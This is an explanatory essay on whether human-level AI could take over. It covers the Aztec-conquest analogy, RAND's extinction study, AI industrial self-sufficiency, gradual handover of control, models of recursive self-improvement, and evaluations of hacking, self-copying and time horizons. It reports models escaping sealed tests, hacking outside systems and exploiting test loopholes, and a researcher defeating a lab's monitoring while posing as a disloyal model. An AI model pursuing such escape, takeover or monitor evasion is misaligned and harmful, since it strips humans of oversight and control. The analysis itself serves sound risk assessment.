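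At the final assault, Spaniards made up about 1% of Cortés's army or less, so one could equally describe the war as a revolt by the Aztecs' enemies with Spanish help. Comparing AIs to the conquistadors therefore supports only the claim that a small group can tip the balance between large ones and end up in control. To do the same, AIs would need a human faction that was already nearly strong enough to win, and human-level AIs would lack the conquistadors' practical experience. They would also need patience, since Spain took 40 years to gain full control of Peru. Meanwhile, the Spanish relied on Inca puppet rulers and local workers, so they never had to replace the labour of the people they conquered.

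AIs could also use machines that people had already connected to them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs may be operating military drones by then, or that people could unknowingly manufacture robots that the AIs could later control. A group of human-level AIs could probably seize or disable some equipment, since human hackers have done so. Controlling most of the world's weapons at once looks far harder, because armed forces use many incompatible systems, keep some of them off any network, and rely on people to fuel, load and repair them.

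Intelligence agencies with thousands of skilled staff have never come close to this. Karnofsky replies that the AIs might greatly outnumber the people who work in computer security, and might have help from the AIs those people use. If people shut down every AI they suspected, they would lose the use of many of their own servers and robots. His argument makes the idea more plausible, but only if most of the defenders' AIs are disloyal. Otherwise the attackers would probably need better weapons than any humans have.

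### Killing everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that human extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but not impossible.

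They thought some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. They still considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat, with the main obstacle being the difficulty of infecting isolated communities. Ordinary global warming would not be enough to kill everyone, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

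To cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while concealing its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. According to The Sociable, RAND also concluded that AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction, if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access and authority.

Causing human extinction is in one respect harder than taking over, since a takeover could leave survivors. If AIs had working factories and robots, 800,000 scattered survivors probably couldn't take back control, even if their descendants repopulated the Earth. But a nuclear war would wreck the power grid and factories the AIs needed, and if the AIs killed most people by any method, they would have to manage without those people's labor.

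### Managing without human labour

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to use human industry for as long as they need it. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they write that an AI doesn't need to invent industrial machines when it can take control of existing ones. It could use today's robots to build better robot factories, and today's laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. They are describing a superintelligence, which they expect to eventually find far more advanced ways of making things. A group of human-level AIs could not count on finding them, so it would have to become self-sufficient with ordinary factories and robots.

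In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow, assuming that AI can do human intellectual work at a competitive cost and that there is no new technology or superintelligence. He argues that AIs with these skills could also operate robots, and that the hardware is largely ready. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and, more recently, to perform surgery, which shows that a machine with a competent operator can do skilled physical work. Robots would also be cheap. One that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

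Binder's estimate comes from American government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. They show, for example, how much electricity and machinery it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium it takes to make an aircraft. He uses these figures to calculate the fastest rate at which these industries together could reproduce themselves if robots did all the work. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would be useless without extra workers.

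Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the notes to an interview with Binder, reports his result that the economy would double every year even under heavy regulation. Others expect energy to limit the pace. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, an online post on the same subject, argued that a solar-powered factory that built copies of itself would take longer to double than the post assumed. Binder estimates a doubling time closer to two years if the economy gives up fossil fuels.

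Growth would be slower at first, because there are few suitable robots today and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. These forecasts assume that investors pay for the factories and that human workers help build them. AIs that had just killed or driven away those workers would have to start with whatever robots already existed. If they had a million robots and needed 100 million, the number would have to double between six and seven times, which would take over six years even at Binder's fastest rate.

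Binder thinks a few tasks that robots can't do would matter little. If humans still had to do one task in 20, they could move to that task from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But AIs without any humans might not survive if they couldn't do that one task. Their economy might be 95% automated and still stop because nothing could replace a damaged transformer. Present-day robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but repairing a power station is much harder.

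The AIs could probably wait years for a chip factory, while most power stations would need fuel or repairs much sooner. A million AI workers would need about 70,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. With no people left to use the rest, the AIs could keep them as spares. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, the stock would take about 50 years to fall to 70,000. If 30% failed each year, it would take about 15. Old chips may fail faster than this, and the AIs would need some physical means of replacing them.

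It seems possible for human-level AIs to become self-sufficient without new science, but only after an enormous amount of construction. AIs that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive and cooperative until the construction was finished.

### Handing over control step by step

People may do much of that construction willingly. Karnofsky expects AIs to take part in companies' most important decisions over time, and perhaps to operate large numbers of vehicles, robots and military aircraft, because this would be profitable. Binder thinks competition would make it hard to refuse the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to another, and a country that gave up the robots would fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival.

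When people give AIs control of something, the AIs no longer have to take it, for example by stealing money or breaking into the electricity grid. Shutting the AIs down also becomes more harmful. Suppose an AI runs a port's cranes, training human operators would take three months, and the city the port supplies has three weeks of food. The port's managers could still legally switch off the AI, but doing so would cause a famine.

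Armies and police forces are the most serious case. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. He warns that with full automation, every state could resemble one that lives on oil money and can ignore its citizens. He is mainly concerned about human rulers, but those rulers would be vulnerable too. Coups often fail when soldiers refuse to take part. If AIs controlled the weapons, a ruler would depend on the AIs' loyalty instead of the soldiers', and human-level AIs might be able to seize power simply by disobeying.

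It is not inevitable that AIs will gain physical power. A company that lets an AI run its warehouse can still replace the AI, and an army can require a person to approve each use of a weapon. Firms and governments could keep trained staff and manual controls, and could buy AIs from several suppliers. These precautions cost money every year and might never be used, so competition would push people to drop them. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice the problem, but if each decision were sensible on its own, there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

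A long handover also makes it less likely that the AIs involved would still be at human level. By Binder's estimates, building the robots and power stations would take years. Human-level AIs could end up in charge of an automated economy only if AI progress stalled for most of that time, or if people held it back while continuing to hand over everything else.

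## How quickly human-level AI could improve itself

People do AI research at a computer, so a human-level AI could do it too. A company that had built one could use copies of it to develop a better model, which would do research faster, and the cycle could repeat. If each round was much quicker than the last, AIs might stay at human level for only a few months, far less time than it takes to build robots and power stations. If each round was slower, the human-level stage could last for years.

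Some feedback of this kind is normal, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback would be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips.

### A simple model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. When *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be all the research that anyone has done so far, and suppose that

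*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures how much progress research produces. To double *A*, total research has to quadruple if *r* is 0.5, double if *r* is 1, and grow by 41% if *r* is 2. Suppose also that the number of chips stays the same, and that AIs do all the research at a rate proportional to *A*.

Each doubling of *A* then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AIs also get through research twice as fast, so each doubling takes

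2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next few go as follows.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With *r* = 0.5, software improves by the same amount each year. With *r* = 1, it doubles every year indefinitely. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.707 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings of *A* would take 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

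### Limits on the explosive case

Nothing real can double infinitely often, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before month 41. Software improvements may reach a ceiling. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

AIs might also be able to improve only part of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AIs can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's cost to nothing, the total falls by only half, so *A* doubles once and then stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". While it lasted, a growth spurt would be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

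Using a discovery also takes time. A better training method speeds up research only after developers have trained a new model with it and tested the result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero.

The delay makes a large difference in the simple model. Suppose *r* is 2, but the company can switch its research to a better model only once every six months. At month 42, when efficiency would already have become infinite without the delay, software is 28 times as efficient as at the start. At month 60 it is about 9,000 times as efficient. This growth is faster than exponential but never infinite, a type that Ord thinks people have neglected. So ruling out infinite growth gives little reassurance about the next five years.

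### Published estimates of *r*

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second (using logarithms). Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled each year, from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They assume that research effort also tripled, because the leading companies' staff and their computing for experiments each grew by roughly that much. This gives

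*r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

which is exactly on the border between slowing down and speeding up. Small changes to the inputs are enough to move it to either side, and the published inputs differ a lot. The first column below contains rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect from other studies, and the rest is simple division.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* if research effort triples each year | *r* if research effort doubles each year |
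|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Nobody can currently narrow this range much, because companies have published little since 2024 about how much computing their training runs use, and almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets. The recent use of AI in research makes the range even harder to narrow. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and *r* is lower than it looks unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

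### How much research a better model adds

The simple model also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the rate of research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and let the rate be proportional to *A*^*s*. Progress then accelerates only when *r* × *s* is greater than 1, so if *r* is 1, *s* must be greater than 1.

One estimate of what sustained self-improvement would require uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For self-improvement to sustain itself, each point would have to increase research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

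Their best evidence falls short of this. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. That puts *s* at about 0.6, so if people and chips stayed constant, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. If one doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 16 and 21.

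Even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

The average could instead understate the effect of recent points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of them added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration is "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

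The pace of progress would not necessarily show when AI self-improvement had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, if companies are adding a lot of money and chips.

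### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes a great deal of computing. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and nearly all the rest went into experiments. If a company had a million human-level AIs doing research, they would have a million ideas, but the company might have enough computing to test only a few thousand.

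Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, observe that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. The effect of a thousandfold increase depends on how well researchers can substitute for computing power. According to one estimate, salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. In standard economic theory, 1% more of an input that makes up a third of costs adds about a third of 1% to output. If that relationship held for very large increases, a thousand times as many researchers would produce 1,000^(1/3), or 10, times as much progress with the same chips. But the extra researchers would add nothing if the existing ones already kept every chip busy with experiments that nobody could improve on.

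The truth is probably between these two extremes. Better researchers should choose better experiments and abandon hopeless ones sooner. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. This helps only if small experiments are informative, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. If researchers always have to test near the largest scale, and that scale keeps growing, experiments will still need a lot of computing power however good the software becomes.

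Another possibility is that the best new methods are useless without more chips. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency had improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most extreme case, in which raising software efficiency helps only until it equals the amount of computing used for training. In their example, with 100 units of computing, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 would raise ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 would add nothing. Another explanation for Gundlach's finding is that developers expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that suited large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might make further progress by finding methods that suited the chips they had.

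Researchers connected with Forethought and Epoch AI have been debating how quickly human-level AI could improve itself since 2025. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing by examining how companies responded when the relative prices changed, but their results were inconclusive. Experiments are still needed, as Anson Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. A company could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra computing to others, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

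If software alone can't sustain the loop, money might. Developers earn more from better models and can spend the revenue on chips and data. This loop is slower because factories and data centres take time to build, and people can block them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

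By Anthropic's own rating, its models did 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Chan and colleagues report this figure and OpenAI's statement that its systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The group is not entirely independent of these companies, since it includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, are also co-authors.

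A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it implies a much smaller change in the speed of research. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, the AI does its part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go 1 / 0.74 times as fast, a gain of 35%. At 90% automation it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest. Anthropic is already limited by work that people still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the main constraint.

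This may explain why the pace of progress has changed less than the way people work. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic did not attribute any sustained doubling of its pace to AI. Some other measures have risen sharply, but they mostly count effort. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He suspects that the steep rise at the end began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers found the model worth using, but it doesn't measure how much more they discovered with it.

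AI models' research judgement may be improving as well as their output. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude Mythos Preview with those of human researchers, and the model's decisions were better 64% of the time. The figure for Anthropic's 2025 models was 50%.

METR came closer to measuring discoveries with a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of skilled work, or about $2,500, with most of that time going to ideas that failed. It then had six AI models continue from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they made only small contributions. At METR's estimate, $10,000 would have paid human experts for an improvement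 of about 4%, so the standard was not especially high. But the models started from software that people had already improved dozens of times, and stronger models have come out since.

IFP, an American think tank, reached a similar overall judgement. It found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but thought that people understood much less about how much this would speed up AI progress. IFP was writing after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

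### Forecasts

Expert opinion was divided well before these figures appeared. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, described by the Future of Life Institute, 53% thought an intelligence explosion was at least as likely as not. The survey defined this as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years because AI had automated most research. Georgetown University's CSET describes a similar division in its report on a workshop it held in July 2025. Some observers take the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, which could rapidly accelerate progress, while others think AI is just another software tool for researchers.

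In August 2025, METR published a pilot study on whether the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI could build its own successor unaided. These forecasts are compatible because an AI could build its successor without doing it much faster than people would.

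Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028 (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). They say limited hardware, diminishing returns and the difficulty of full automation could prevent such an explosion (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026). They still want governments to prepare before one starts, for example by placing auditors inside AI companies and creating the means to shut down dangerous experiments.

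The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since moved towards an earlier date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress might stall for lack of energy or chips, although the company considers this unlikely. AI might make research far more efficient while humans continue to direct it, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over its own development completely. Anthropic places itself on the second path. If that is right, AI could already be speeding up its own development while still depending on the judgement of a few people.

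### How long AI would stay at human level

How long the human-level stage would last depends on *r*, but it depends just as much on how many times software would have to double to get from human level to superintelligence and on how long the first doubling would take. The last two numbers are unknown, so the table below uses invented values. It again assumes that AIs do all the research and that the number of chips stays constant.

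| *r* | 5 doublings, first takes 12 months | 5 doublings, first takes 1 month | 10 doublings, first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 years | 2.6 years | 85 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 years | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

For a gap of five doublings, a weak loop that starts fast takes 2.6 years, slightly less than the 2.8 years for a strong loop that starts slowly. Software efficiency already triples each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months, so research would have to go about seven and a half times as fast for the first doubling to take one month. The tenfold gain from a thousand times as many researchers would be enough. That increase in labour could happen soon after the first human-level AI, even if *r* is low and progress then slows down. A low *r* protects much better if superintelligence is many doublings away, as the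 right-hand column shows.

Computing power would also grow, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. If extra computing can replace better software, this growth alone would be equivalent to five doublings in 2.3 years and ten in 4.6. The paper also counts improvements in software and in techniques for getting useful work out of a trained model, and concludes that the combined effect is like increasing computing more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, five doublings take about a year and ten take two, without any acceleration from AI researchers.

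Developers can't keep increasing their computing power this quickly for long, and training techniques may run into limits of their own. But AI would stay at human level for decades only if people decided to stop improving it, or if the self-improvement loop were weak, computing growth slowed sharply, and superintelligence were many doublings away. If *r* is 1 or more and AIs do nearly all the research, the human-level stage is more likely to last months or a few years, and at *r* = 2 it could end before a government could negotiate a treaty about it.

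### Whether a faster loop brings dominance

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The simple model can illustrate this with two companies that are identical except that one is three months behind. Each takes 12 months to double its software's efficiency for the first time. If *r* is 0.5, the leader's software is 14% more efficient than the follower's after one year and 7% more efficient after three, so the lead shrinks. If *r* is 1, the lead stays at 19%. If *r* is 2, it grows from 22% after one year to 157% after three, even though the follower is still only three months behind.

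But software that is 2.6 times as efficient may not be enough to defeat anyone. It lets a company train an equally capable model with about 40% as much computing power, and a rival with 2.6 times as many chips could match that. The lead would also shrink if the rival stole the company's methods, or if the company reached the limit of software efficiency first. To become much more powerful than its rivals, a company would need either a long period of explosive growth or a big advantage in something other than software.

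The loop might also fail to improve the abilities an AI would need for a takeover. It requires only AIs that are good at AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "narrow" capability. They think acceleration is more likely at first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. It is also easy to check whether a cyberattack worked, but not whether an AI chose the right human allies. A fast loop could therefore produce AIs that were superhuman at hacking but no better than a capable person at political judgement. Cunningham and colleagues say narrow progress could spread to other abilities, for instance if AIs discovered a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

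Even an AI that was superhuman at everything would begin in its developer's data centres. Its lead in ability could grow in weeks, but gaining physical power would take longer unless people had already given it that power. The danger would be greatest if its developers could not see what was happening. Chan and colleagues expect that humans may have little or no oversight of fully automated research. A company might then learn that its AIs had surpassed human level only after the AIs had gained control of the computers they ran on.

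## What tests of current systems show

No test directly measures whether an AI could take over the world. Nobody can safely stage a real attempt, and a realistic simulation would have to include governments, armies and millions of people reacting to the AI. The outcome would also depend on what the AI could access and how well people defended themselves. Testers therefore measure separate abilities that a takeover would probably need, such as hacking or finishing long projects, and use the results to judge the risk.

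### What a test can rule out

Testers can conclude more from a failure than from a pass. An AI that can't break into a poorly defended network can't carry out a takeover that depends on hacking, but an AI that does break in may still lack everything else a takeover requires.

Most tests are also much easier than the dangerous tasks they stand for, as Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. For example, a developer might ask a model questions about biological weapons, but answering them is far easier than guiding an amateur through making one. Easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. Karnofsky proposes using "limit evals" once models start to pass. These are the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. In the biological case, a model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making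 a weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could show that it was safe, and he thinks developers should then assume that it may well have the dangerous ability.

Tests this hard are expensive. The online post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that the cost rises as models improve, partly because testers must pay skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison.

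A failed test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model held back. According to the International AI Safety Report, extracted on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Outside testers often have little time as well. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in the company's policies or had dangerous goals.

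### How long a task AIs can complete

A takeover would be a long project, so the time horizon is probably the most relevant general measure. METR runs each model several times on a large set of software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of that time. If *h* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

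1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours and 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

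METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to measure the model's time horizon. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 of METR's tasks took people longer than eight hours, and that METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six tries. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A stronger model would fail fewer tasks, so the upper end of its interval would be even less certain.

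METR's figures can still give a rough idea of what a 16-hour horizon means. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, so *b* is about 1 if *h* is 16.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the AI completes it |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 100 hours | 14% |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 0.8% |

The figures in the last two rows could be much too low, because they extend the curve well beyond the tasks METR had used and 16 hours was a minimum. Cotra gives another reason to distrust them: people usually divide long projects into shorter ones. If AIs could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project of any size by handing out pieces of it. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. It would probably work worse for a takeover than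 for software, whose parts a team can test separately.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

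### Judgement and ordinary work

All these horizons come from software and research tasks, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. A takeover would involve many problems whose answers a computer can't check.

The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the best models are improving at this too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year ago, and now rates Opus 5.5 and others as "borderline above the bar".

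Models also do worse at real work than at METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often the company's agents complete its staff's research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The curve for Mythos Preview predicts success rates of 84% on three-hour tasks and 73% on six-hour tasks. Success rates at OpenAI also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

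In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AIs reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He thinks the gap between these figures and METR's discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. Part of the gap arises because METR measures difficulty by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. Staff also give AIs ambiguous or impossible tasks, though Naam tried to adjust OpenAI's figure for this. But an AI planning a takeover would face ambiguous problems all the time, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how it would cope.

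Outside AI companies, the Center for AI Safety tests agents on jobs from freelancing websites. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the best models produce passable work about a fifth of the time, up from 2.5% a year earlier. An AI that fails about four in five of these jobs is not yet at human level by the remote-worker standard. This is some reassurance about the risk of a takeover by many AI workers that could replace anybody, but less about a takeover by an AI that needs only a few strong abilities.

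### Breaking in, copying and hiding

Of the abilities a takeover would need, current models are strongest at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack fully. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten runs.

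With only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If every step had to work the first time, a 60% success rate would require 98.4% reliability per step. At that reliability, the 50-step plan in the earlier illustration would work about 45% of the time. But an agent can retry a failed step, so its reliability per step may well be lower. A takeover would also include steps that have little in common with hacking, such as recruiting an official.

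The institute has also tested some of the abilities that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But a model that has some of these abilities may still fail at the whole task. If it needed four abilities in succession and had a 60% chance of success with each, it would complete all four steps only 13% of the time, though it could try again if nobody noticed.

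Models have also hacked real systems. Besides the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, Claude models escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of outside organisations, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. Anadolu Agency reported in July that there were three. These intrusions show that models can hack systems that weren't built for a test, but they give little evidence that a model could keep control of a system once its owners responded.

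METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents early in the year could not have kept an unauthorised deployment going against a determined effort to stop it. The agents were weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries than at engineering. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its autumn assessments of Anthropic dealt with narrower questions, so the report's conclusion should not be applied to the models of November.

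The conclusion also depended on how well companies could monitor their models. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a disloyal model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Companies could read much of a model's reasoning because the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. A future model that could plan an escape without writing anything down would need less skill to succeed.

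### Thresholds and tripwires

Developers' safety policies set thresholds for particular dangers, and developers are supposed to strengthen the safeguards on a model that reaches a threshold. Karnofsky's sketch suggests six similar "tripwires". Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the other two concern persuasion and AI research.

| Tripwire | Evidence by November 2026 | What a takeover would also need |
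|---|---|---|
| Helping a non-expert make a catastrophic weapon, or a state make a far worse one | Developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out some of this ability | A way to control survivors and keep the power on |
| Raising a mid-level state's hackers to the top rank, or finding valuable software flaws far faster | OpenAI says Astra has reached its own "critical" cyber level | Lasting control of the systems after people respond |
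| Making professional persuasion far cheaper | AI has outperformed professional canvassers in an experiment | Allies who keep a dangerous secret for months |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed an early-warning threshold | A more capable successor, and time to use it |

Karnofsky chose the dangers on his list partly by the damage they could cause. He looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Most of the dangers involve people misusing AI, and a weapon that killed millions would meet his standard even if it gave no AI any power. He mentions planning, coordination and evading oversight only as possible additions to the list, although a takeover would depend heavily on all three. He left them off partly because he expects tests of AI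 research to give some indication of how well AIs can work together on complex projects.

A company may also treat a threshold as reached without having shown that the model is dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models in 2025 with extra protection against their use for weapons because they could not rule out that the models were dangerous.

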